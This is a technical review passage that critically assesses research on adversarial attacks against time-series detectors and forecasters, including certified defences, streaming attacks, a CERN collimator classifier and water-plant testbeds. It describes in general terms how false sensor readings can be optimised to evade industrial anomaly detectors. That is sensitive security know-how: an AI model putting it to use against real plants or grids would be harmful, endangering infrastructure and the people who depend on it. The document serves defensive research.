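*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) bases its detector on the difference between local and global traces. The detector protects classifiers and labels each batch of series as clean, partly attacked or fully attacked. "Partly" refers to how many series in the batch were altered, not how many readings in a series.

The detector transforms each series in two ways. A Fourier transform describes the series as a sum of waves that run through its whole length, so Kocal and colleagues expect it to reveal changes spread over the whole series. A wavelet transform also records when each fluctuation occurs, and they expect it to reveal brief irregularities. For each transform, the detector learns how much clean series deviate and flags any series whose deviation exceeds a high percentile. It then calculates the share of the batch flagged under each transform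 and uses the larger share. It treats the batch as clean if that share is below 13% and as fully attacked if it is above 87%.

With changes of up to 0.1, the detector correctly classified 40 of 42 fully attacked batches, which came from six datasets and seven attacks. The two it missed were both altered by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. When changes were limited to 0.01, the average share of series flagged under four gradient attacks fell from 82–93% to 43–58%.

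The 13% threshold leaves little margin. On five datasets, the detector flagged between 3.7% and 12.2% of clean series, and it had to stay below 13% to classify these batches correctly. Kocal and colleagues chose the threshold using data from the same collection. On the sixth dataset, BasicMotions, the Fourier score flagged every clean series but no attacked series under five of the seven attacks. The wavelet score handled this dataset well, but the detector uses the larger of the two scores' flagged shares, so it still misclassified the clean batch.

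Using both the Fourier and wavelet scores clearly helped, but which one catches an attack depends more on the data than on whether the perturbation is local or global. If the Fourier score were better at catching global perturbations, as proposed, it should have the advantage on FGSM and BIM, which both change every reading. With BasicMotions excluded, it flagged 99% of BIM series and the wavelet score flagged 89%, but for FGSM the shares were 80% and 92%. On one dataset of motion recordings, the Fourier score missed every FGSM series and the wavelet score caught all of them. Both scores easily detected ElasticNet, an attack that favours sparse changes.

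As for cost, Kocal and colleagues call the time for detection negligible compared with training and attacking all 14 of their candidate classifiers, but they don't give a figure. The paper's headline saving of 77.68% is for the whole system, which identifies the type of attack and then reuses classifiers that resisted it on similar data. (The savings it lists for clean, fully attacked and partly attacked data average 76.67%.)

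### Attacks on the detector itself

A learned detector can fail because an attack leaves only a faint trace or because the attacker has misled the detector. The concealed attack by Sokerin and colleagues misled the detector by following the gradient of a trained discriminator. Earlier, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) showed in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* that FGSM and PGD could seriously disrupt three of the best anomaly detectors then available.

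All three detectors are local because they predict or reconstruct short stretches of data from many sensors and raise an alarm when the error is too large. The table shows F1 scores for two of them under PGD, with each change limited to a tenth of a standard deviation. In the black-box version, the attacker computed the perturbation on a simpler model and applied it to the real detector.

| Detector | Data | No attack | White-box | Black-box |
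|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | Synthetic | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT | Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT | Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT | Computer servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The Korea Aerospace Research Institute was using the third detector, CLMPPCA, to monitor its KOMPSAT-5 satellite. The white-box attacks multiplied the detector's prediction error by up to 42, and its F1 score was 0.50 on all ten of the satellite's subsystems. The developers reproduced the problem and took the system offline while they looked for a defence.

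Tariq and colleagues attribute the loss in most of these tests to false alarms, because the attack pushed the anomaly score above the threshold almost everywhere. The figures reported for MSCRED don't quite fit this explanation. A detector that flags everything has a recall (the share of anomalies it detects) of 1, and with about 1% anomalies its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) would be about 0.01. The paper reports a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.49. Averaging over the normal and anomalous classes would explain the recall but not the precision. For the rover data, the main text attributes the loss to false alarms, but an appendix reports more missed anomalies.

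These experiments don't show that local detectors notice global perturbations. The scores rose sharply under FGSM and PGD, but those attacks were designed to increase the detectors' own errors. An attacker who wants to mislead a separate forecaster has no reason to increase the detector's error, and one who knows about the detector would try to keep that error low. Tariq and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to mislead a forecaster while keeping the detector's error low.

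On MSCRED, a sparse attack raised the anomaly score nearly as much as the dense attacks FGSM and PGD did, and also kept it above the threshold throughout. An attacker could therefore mislead this detector without changing every reading.

### Choosing the training data

A detector can also be easy to evade because it learned to accept too wide a range of data as normal. In hospital data, one patient's ordinary glucose level may be high enough to look like an attack on another patient. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains detectors only on patients whose data is hard to exploit.

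They first simulate an attack on every patient and record its impact over time, measured as the squared change in a vital sign multiplied by how strongly that sign is associated with the predicted outcome. They then compare these impact profiles using DTW and divide the patients into two groups, each with similar profiles. The detector trains on clean data and adversarial examples from the lower-impact group. The adversarial examples are meant to keep it from treating every slightly unusual reading as an attack.

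The tests cover glucose prediction for 12 people with diabetes, and death and sepsis prediction for thousands of hospital patients. The table compares three detectors trained this way with the same detectors trained on clean data from everyone. The gains in recall are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 would count as 20%.

| Detector | Largest gain in recall, black-box attack | Average gain in recall, FGSM | Precision before and after, FGSM |
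|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours (kNN) | 27.8%, glucose | 9.9% | 0.60 → 0.39 |
| One-class SVM | 89.8%, mortality | 1.9% | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| MAD-GAN | About none | None | 1.00 → 1.00 |

For the black-box attack, the average gain over all nine combinations of detector and dataset was 16.2%. About ten percentage points of that came from one combination, the one-class SVM on the mortality data. The largest gain on the sepsis data was 3.1%. There was an improvement with kNN under FGSM, but the share of alarms that were false rose from 40% to 61%.

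Elnawawy and colleagues also chose a strange baseline. For kNN and the one-class SVM, they set the alarm threshold so that about half of the training data would lie beyond it. This setting suits their own method, because half of its training data are adversarial. The comparison detectors were trained only on clean data, so they would wrongly flag roughly half of similar clean inputs.

Elnawawy and colleagues call kNN local because it relies on nearest neighbours, but MAD-GAN is local in time because it scores sequences of only 12 time steps. MAD-GAN's precision is nearly 1, so a local detector can work very well against some attacks.

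A much simpler local detector might also have worked on the mortality data. The attacker's false pacemaker rates were between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest genuine rate in the dataset was 130. A fixed threshold of 140 would catch every false rate with no false alarms on the recorded data. The gain of 89.8% is therefore partly due to the one-class SVM's poor performance on an easy problem.

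Training on the less vulnerable patients raised recall for the more vulnerable ones from 0.65 to 0.71, averaged over five detectors, four attacks and the three datasets. Against PGD, the method did slightly worse than detectors trained on clean and adversarial data from all patients, with an average recall of 0.62 compared with 0.65. In all these tests, the attacker was unaware of the detector.

### A guarantee for a single window

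In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) modify an existing anomaly detector so that they can prove, with 99.9% confidence, that its classification of a window won't change under any perturbation below a certain size. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the detector.

#### Randomised smoothing

The method makes many noisy copies of the window by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading. The detector scores each copy, and the median score replaces the original score. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 copies and a default $\sigma$ of 0.5.

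An attack that moves the window by a distance $r$ (the square root of the perturbation's energy) moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The new median must then lie between two percentiles of the old scores,

$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

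where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $r = \sigma = 0.5$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile of an anomalous window's scores is still above the alarm threshold, no perturbation of size 0.5 or less can silence the alarm. If the 84th percentile of a normal window's scores is below the threshold, none can trigger one. The certified distance is the largest $r$ for which the relevant condition holds.

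#### From ordinary distance to DTW

Ordinary distance is a poor measure for time series because delaying a heartbeat by one step can change many readings a lot without changing its shape. DTW allows for such delays, here of up to four steps. To extend the guarantee to DTW, Liu and colleagues draw a band around the window. At each step, the top of the band is the highest reading within four steps on either side, and the bottom is the lowest. A series stretched or delayed by up to four steps stays inside the band. The ordinary distance from an altered series to the band is therefore never larger than its DTW distance from the original window.

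Suppose every series further than $r$ from the original leaves the band by at least $e$. Then any series whose DTW distance from the original is less than $e$ must be within $r$, where the smoothing guarantee applies. So $e$ is the certified DTW radius.

To calculate it, let $\Delta_t$ be the distance from reading $t$ to the further edge of the band, $M$ the largest $\Delta_t$, and $R = \sqrt{\sum_t \Delta_t^2}$. The paper gives a radius of 0 if $r \le R$ and otherwise

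$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

This formula appears to overstate the smallest excess an attacker needs. It is correct for an attacker who moves every reading to the edge of the band and then moves one reading further. But an attacker can go the same distance from the original with a smaller excess by spreading the excess over all the readings in proportion to $\Delta_t$, which reduces it to the minimum possible, $r - R$.

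For example, if each of 50 readings is 0.05 from the edge and $r = 0.5$, the formula gives a radius of 0.31, while the true minimum is 0.15. The larger radius might still be valid, because the DTW distance can be greater than the excess, but the argument above doesn't prove it. The radii reported in the experiments may therefore be too large.

#### Which windows get a guarantee

A window gets a guarantee only if $r$ is larger than $R$, so its readings have to stay close to the edges of the band. This favours windows that change little over four steps. With 1,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, $r$ can be at most about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. But the paper reports individual radii as high as 2.35 with these settings, which is hard to explain. If an hourly load series follows a daily sine wave with a standard deviation of 1, $R$ is almost 9 for a 50-hour window, so the certified radius is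 0.

In tests of three detectors on eight datasets, the share of windows with a guarantee ranged from 10.6% to 99.9%, and the average radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. These radii are small. With a single sensor and no stretching in time, a guarantee with a radius of 0.2 covers an attack that changes all 50 readings by only 0.028 each.

#### The price in clean accuracy

The effect of the added noise on performance without an attack varies widely. With $\sigma = 0.5$, F1 rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and fell in 11, with an average rise of 0.015 across all 24. The largest fall was from 0.778 to 0.550, for the TimesNet detector on water-quality data, and the largest rise was from 0.672 to 0.949. More noise usually increases the radius but can greatly reduce F1. On the server data, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 increased one detector's average radius from 0.121 to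 0.456 but cut its F1 from 0.673 to 0.315.

These F1 scores count an entire anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading in it, which makes detection look easier than it is. A detector that flags 5% of readings at random would get full credit for 92% of anomalies that last 50 readings.

Liu and colleagues also tested attacks with a DTW distance of up to 1, well beyond the average certified radius. On one dataset, the attack reduced an unprotected detector's F1 from 0.682 to 0.084. The F1 under attack was 0.761 with an earlier form of randomised smoothing and 0.948 with the new method. The DTW calculation can't explain the higher score, because it changes the size of the guarantee but not the detector's output. The gain presumably comes from other differences between the methods, such as the use of the median.

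#### Windows in a stream

The guarantee covers only one window of 50 readings. In a stream, windows overlap and each has its own radius, but, as with a single-step residual test, nothing limits the total change over time. An attacker who changes every reading by 0.02 stays within a distance of 0.14 of the clean series in every window, however long the attack lasts.

The guarantee also protects the detector's verdict on a window, but doesn't ensure that the detector notices a perturbation. It prevents an attacker from hiding a real fault. But if the window is clean and the attacker's target is a forecaster that reads the same data, the guarantee helps the attacker, because the detector will, up to the stated confidence, raise no alarm for any perturbation within the certified radius.

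## Evidence from data streams and working systems

A model that forecasts every hour from the latest 480 readings uses each reading in 480 forecasts. An attacker who falsifies a reading at the meter can do so only once, so all 480 inputs must contain the same false value. Most of the experiments described so far ignored this limit and attacked each input window separately. In the ILID tests, for example, an average hour appears in three or four of the overlapping transformer inputs, and the attack could give it a different false value in each.

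### One false value for each moment

Suppose a model reads three hourly loads and computes the first minus the second plus the third. An attacker can move any reading by up to 1 MW and wants every forecast to be too high. Attacking three successive windows separately gives these changes:

| | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First window | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Second window | | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
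| Third window | | | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Each forecast rises by 3 MW, but the changes to the input are inconsistent at every hour that appears in more than one window. If the true load at noon was 50 MW, the model receives 51 MW for noon in one window, 49 in the next, and 51 in the one after that.

With only one change per hour, the attacker can raise the three forecasts by at most 3 MW in total, instead of 9 MW. The effects of the changes at 11:00 and 13:00 cancel out over the three windows, and the noon change counts once instead of three times. Raising all five readings by 1 MW reaches this maximum and raises each forecast by 1 MW.

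The loss depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs only one wrong forecast can still move it by the full 3 MW. One who doesn't care about the direction of the errors can alternate between +1 and −1, which pushes the forecasts up by 3, down by 3 and up again.

Such tricks are less effective when windows are longer and their weights are irregular. In the earlier example with 480 readings and weights of ±1 in no particular pattern, attacking each window separately with changes of 0.2 per reading shifts every output by 96. A single stream of changes of the same size can still shift one chosen output by 96, but over a long stream the typical shift is only about 10, less than half the output's ordinary noise. If all the weights have the same sign, a constant offset produces the full shift in every window.

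For a linear model, the best sustained attack is roughly a steady wave at the frequency the model responds to most strongly, which gives the defender a pattern to look for. If the wave switches between +0.2 and −0.2 and the residuals are independent, a test that checks every frequency at a 1% false-alarm rate detects the wave about a third of the time in 480 readings and almost every time in 1,920. An attacker who wants every forecast to be wrong has to keep the attack going, so the defender can collect evidence for weeks.

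#### Comparing inputs with stored readings

A defender can detect contradictory values by storing each reading when it first arrives and comparing it with the value for the same hour in later inputs. In the example, the noon reading would fail this check as soon as it changed from 51 to 49. The check needs no model of normal behaviour, and its only false alarms would come from legitimate corrections, such as an operator revising a meter reading.

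A consistency check has to compare the values the model receives with a stored copy that the attacker can't alter. If the attacker changes the readings at the meter, the stored copy will contain the same false values, so the two will match.

Although this check examines one reading at a time, it would expose most of the global attacks in the earlier experiments if someone carried them out on a stream. Those experiments therefore give the attacker an unrealistic advantage. But the check does not protect against an attacker who uses only one false value for each moment.

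### Attacking before the rest of the series arrives

The standard attacks also start from a complete series. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* that in a stream, the attacker sees only past readings and can alter only later ones. Waiting gives the attacker more information but leaves fewer readings to change. To alter all 480 inputs to one load forecast, the attacker has to start twenty days ahead.

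Gong and colleagues get around this by training a network to imitate an ordinary attack. That attack sees each training series in full, while the network learns to predict the attack's next change from the readings so far. This can work because successive readings depend on each other, so past readings contain some information about which changes will be useful later. *INTARG* likewise works from a limited buffer of recent data. In *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the attacker can't reverse a decision to attack or skip an item, and has to judge whether an easier target is likely to come along.

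A limit on the average perturbation makes patience worthwhile. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, let the attacker save any unused allowance and spend it at a more important moment. They prove a limit on how much such an attacker can reduce a model's average performance over the whole stream, provided the model adds normally distributed noise to each input item. If performance is measured from 0 to 1, the loss is at most

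$$w\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $w$ is the number of items in the window, $\varepsilon$ the average size of the perturbation per item, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and erf the error function.

Unlike Liu and colleagues' guarantee for a single window, this one covers a stream of any length. But it weakens quickly as the window grows. With two items in the window, it rules out a total loss of performance if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1.35\sigma$. With 480 items, the limit is about $0.005\sigma$, so it would be almost useless for the load forecaster. Kumar and colleagues used two-item windows in their attacks, although each item in their motion-sensor test was a block of 250 time steps.

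Kumar and colleagues also consider an attacker who can change an item again in every window. The bound has the same formula, with $\varepsilon$ now averaged over all the altered copies, so it can't be used to measure how much an attacker loses by having to commit to one value. They haven't shown that the bound is tight, so the real difference could be large.

### Temporally unified perturbations

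Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) measure part of this loss in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. They require the change at each moment to be identical in every window that contains that moment, and no larger than 10% of the original reading. Their attack adds up the gradients from all these windows, moves the shared value in the direction that increases the total error, and repeats this ten times.

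They tested it on transformer temperatures, electricity consumption and road traffic, with four forecasters of different designs (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer). Each forecaster read 96 values and predicted the next 96. For comparison, they ran eight existing attacks on each window separately. When this produced conflicting changes for the same moment, they picked one at random. The table shows the rise in mean squared error, averaged over the forecasters.

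| Data | New attack, white-box | Best existing attack, white-box | New attack, black-box | Best existing attack, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Electricity | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

An attack can therefore keep to one value per moment and still do harm, though usually not much. The 25.7% for electricity is largely due to iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three. The existing attacks are also a weak baseline, because choosing at random among their conflicting changes destroys most of the coordination between readings. The resulting changes may not be much more harmful than noise of the same size, which the study doesn't test.

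#### How much strength survives

One experiment, using only TimesNet and the traffic data, compares the new attack with existing attacks that can change each window separately. FGSM raised the squared error by 85.9%, PGD by 59.6%, and the strongest existing attack by 105.3%. The new attack, which uses one value per moment, raised it by 15.5%, or about 15% to 26% as much, depending on the comparison. FGSM with a random choice among the conflicting values for each moment raised it by only 3.8%.

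The surviving share could be even smaller, because the unrestricted attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. PGD's ten steps together were just long enough to get from the original reading to the limit. If its random start was on the opposite side of the reading, it couldn't reach the limit, which may be why it did worse than FGSM. BIM's result matched FGSM's exactly. This would happen if the gradient's signs never changed over the ten steps, but it could also mean that the repeated steps didn't work as intended.

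The restriction was much less of a disadvantage when the attacker didn't have the target model. Perturbations computed on TimesNet without the restriction raised the other three forecasters' errors by at most 0.2% on average, compared with 0.9% for the new attack. Both increases are tiny, and on SegRNN every attack slightly improved the forecasts. Summing gradients over many windows probably removes changes that depend on quirks of one model in one window. *GENADA* (2026) still describes designing transferable, temporally consistent perturbations as an active research direction.

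#### What the attack knows about the future

The method chooses the perturbation at each time step using every window that contains that step and the true values those windows should predict. The last of these values comes 191 steps later, or almost eight days in hourly data. An attacker working live would have to forecast them, so the results probably overstate what is possible in real time.

Su and colleagues also found that the error under attack fell as they lengthened the input from 48 to 120 readings. This need not contradict Kumar and colleagues' bound, which weakens with longer windows, because the bound describes the worst case, and Su and colleagues plot the error itself rather than how much the attack increased it. A forecaster with more history usually makes smaller errors even on clean data.

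They didn't test any detectors, but from plots of a few examples, they describe their perturbations as smoother and more regular than those of the existing attacks. This is consistent with the steady wave that works best against a linear model. If the smoothness holds more generally, committing to one value per moment makes an attack less harmful but also removes some of the sawtooth that short-range roughness measures detect. Smoother perturbations might also be harder for ILID to detect.

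### Aligning crystals at the Large Hadron Collider

Engineers at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, use bent crystals to steer stray particles out of the collider's beam and into an absorber. This works only within a narrow range of crystal angles. A motor rotates the crystal to search for that range while two monitors record particle losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. A convolutional network classifies each sliding window of the two signals as showing channelling (the crystal is steering the particles properly), partial channelling or no channelling. Human operators use its output to find the right angle.

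Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) test this network in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*. They use adversarial attacks to search for the worst case of natural disturbances such as electronic noise and beam fluctuations.

#### What counts as a plausible disturbance

Beam fluctuations affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each separately. Fink and colleagues therefore write the change to monitor $c$ at time $t$ as

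$$\delta_{t,c} = a_c\,u_t + b_c\,v_{t,c}$$

where $u_t$ and $v_{t,c}$ lie between −1 and 1. The shared part $u_t$ is the same for both monitors. They set $a_c$ to 10% of the signal's standard deviation in the window and $b_c$ to 2%, which they consider a cautious upper limit based on recorded noise.

Within these limits, PGD failed to change the class of 79.4% of the 296 test windows. PGD from a second software library failed on 83.8%, a difference due only to the choice of software. When the attack could change the two monitors' readings independently within the same overall limit, it failed on 66.9%.

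The results depended even more on whether the attack accounted for how the data was prepared. Before classification, the software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fills any unused positions with zeros. Only 9.5% of windows appeared to withstand an attack applied after these steps. But many of the altered inputs could not have come from a real signal, because their mean or standard deviation was wrong or the added zeros had changed. When Fink and colleagues checked the altered inputs against the full processing chain, the share of windows that withstood the attack rose to 76.7%. Studies that attack rescaled windows directly may therefore greatly exaggerate how vulnerable a working system is.

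#### Adversarial training

They then continued training the network on attacked examples. The table shows the share of windows that withstood PGD. The first percentage in each row is the limit on the shared disturbance, and the second is the limit on the separate noise.

| Limits | Original network | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 10% and 2% | 79.4% | 86.2% |
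| 20% and 4% | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The largest gain, 18.6 percentage points, is for disturbances twice as large as those they consider plausible. Within the plausible limits, the gain is 6.8 points, or 20 more windows. After the training, accuracy on clean data rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of only one window. About one window in seven still failed within the plausible limits, and the true share may be higher because PGD can miss successful attacks.

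#### Errors that persist across windows

In the experiment most relevant to streams, Fink and colleagues attacked several windows at once. They computed one perturbation for windows 190 to 205 of a recorded scan, and each reading kept the same altered value in every window that contained it. The network's classification changed from channelling to partial channelling throughout the targeted stretch. Its probabilities changed smoothly, and the rest of the scan looked normal.

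The evidence is a single scan, judged from a plot, and the perturbation was optimised with the entire stretch available. It shows that a persistent error is possible within the study's noise limits, but not how often one would occur. In practice, such an error would mostly waste time on another scan, and operators normally keep the risk low by aligning the crystals with low-intensity beams.

### Requiring several windows to agree

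Many monitoring systems act only after several windows in a row are assigned the same class. This would protect them well if the windows failed independently. PGD changed the class of 20.6% of the CERN windows, and at that rate five independent failures in a row would happen only about 0.04% of the time.

Consecutive windows share all but one of their readings, so an unusual stretch that causes an error in one window can cause the same error in the next, until the windows have moved past the stretch or newer readings outweigh it. A rule that required five matching answers would not have stopped the error at CERN, which lasted for 16 windows.

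The rule still makes an attack harder, since one set of false readings has to work in every window. Su and colleagues' results suggest that this can prevent much of the damage. How much the rule protects a particular system depends on how much the model's treatment of the same readings changes as they move through the window.

Comparing windows that don't overlap would remove the shared readings, but a load forecaster with a 480-hour window would then need another twenty days of data. An attacker who controls the meters for that long could also choose new false values for the second window without contradicting the first. At CERN, non-overlapping windows cover different crystal angles, so they shouldn't agree anyway. Repeating the scan would be more useful against natural noise, which is unlikely to produce the same error twice.

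### Falsified readings in water plants

Researchers have falsified sensor readings on real equipment many times. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design is a small working plant with six treatment stages. Its public dataset records 51 sensors and actuators every second over seven normal days and four days with attacks. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) explains that the dataset contains 36 attacks, each meant to cause a particular physical effect, such as a tank overflow.

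A second testbed, Water Distribution (WADI), adds 15 attacks. *MAD-GAN* (2019) describes one in which a falsely low level reading made the controller switch on an intake pump and cut the supply to the next stage, so the first tanks overflowed while those downstream ran low. The attacks on the two testbeds last between 1.5 and 30 minutes.

These experiments show that false readings can make a controller do physical damage, but the experimenters chose the false values to suit the plant rather than computing a small change to every reading to mislead a neural network. Stuxnet, which slowed the centrifuges at a nuclear plant and sent false sensor readings to hide this, belongs in the same category. It proves that attackers have falsified readings in a real industrial system. Tampering with a household meter or a solar inverter would likewise prove only that someone had falsified energy data,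 unless there were also evidence that the attacker had optimised the values against a model.

### Optimised readings on real equipment

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) study attacks closer to those in the earlier experiments. They compute false readings that hide a physical attack from an autoencoder, which reconstructs the current state of the plant from recent readings. The detector raises an alarm if the average reconstruction error over the last 60 seconds is too large. Although the detector covers all 82 sensors in the tested part of WADI, it is local because it covers only a short stretch of time.

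The white-box version repeatedly finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error and tries other values from that sensor's normal range until the alarm would stay off. The black-box version records normal traffic and trains a network on it. The network then turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones within milliseconds, without querying the detector, since a query might raise an alarm.

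On recorded WADI data, changing the readings from 4 of the 82 sensors reduced the share of attacked moments that the detector caught from 68% to 12%. Replaying old readings raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the sensors, because the old readings no longer matched those from the other sensors. Erba and colleagues also carried out their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed, so optimised false readings are feasible on real equipment, at least for an attacker with access to the plant's network.

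This is also good evidence that a local detector can fail against false readings designed to evade it. It isn't evidence that a whole-series detector would do better, since none was tested. The attack also differs from a small global perturbation of a forecaster's input, because it replaces a few sensors' readings with values from anywhere in their normal range, and it misleads the detector itself.

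Other experiments on SWaT data show how the plant limits the attacker. For the flow sensors, *ConAML* (2020) derives inequalities from the layout of the pipes, which its false readings must satisfy. The attacks still evaded the detectors, even though the testbed's managers had helped to verify these inequalities. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), the attacker had to falsify one signal to hide tampering with one water-quality sensor, but eight to hide an attack on several parts of the plant. Sensor noise made some attacks impossible to hide.

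Noise computed from gradients can also trigger alarms. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) added such noise to SWaT data, and changing the sensor readings by only 1% substantially reduced the accuracy of a detector that combined a recurrent network with CUSUM. Many of the errors were false alarms, as in most of the tests by Tariq and colleagues.

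### Attacks on deployed models

None of these works documents an attacker using an optimised global perturbation against a deployed model. Such attacks may still have happened, since these works are experiments rather than surveys of incidents, and an attack might be mistaken for an ordinary bad forecast. The nearest case is Tariq and colleagues' attack on the KOMPSAT-5 satellite's anomaly detector, but that was a research test, and its target was the detector itself.

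The testbeds are much less informative about how often a detector would catch such an attack in practice. According to *SRLR* (2025), about 12% of the points in SWaT's test data are under attack, far more than should occur in a working plant. On WADI, 77% of the alarms from Erba and colleagues' detector were correct before any concealment, and it wrongly flagged 1% of normal seconds. In continuous operation, that would mean about 14 minutes of false alarms a day. If only one second in 1,000 were under attack, about 6% of the flagged seconds would belong to real attacks.

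WADI also has only 15 separate attacks. They produced many thousands of attacked readings over two days, but readings from the same attack are not independent evidence. Even a detector that caught all 15 could miss up to about a fifth of similar attacks, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater for small global perturbations, because none of the 15 attacks was of that kind.
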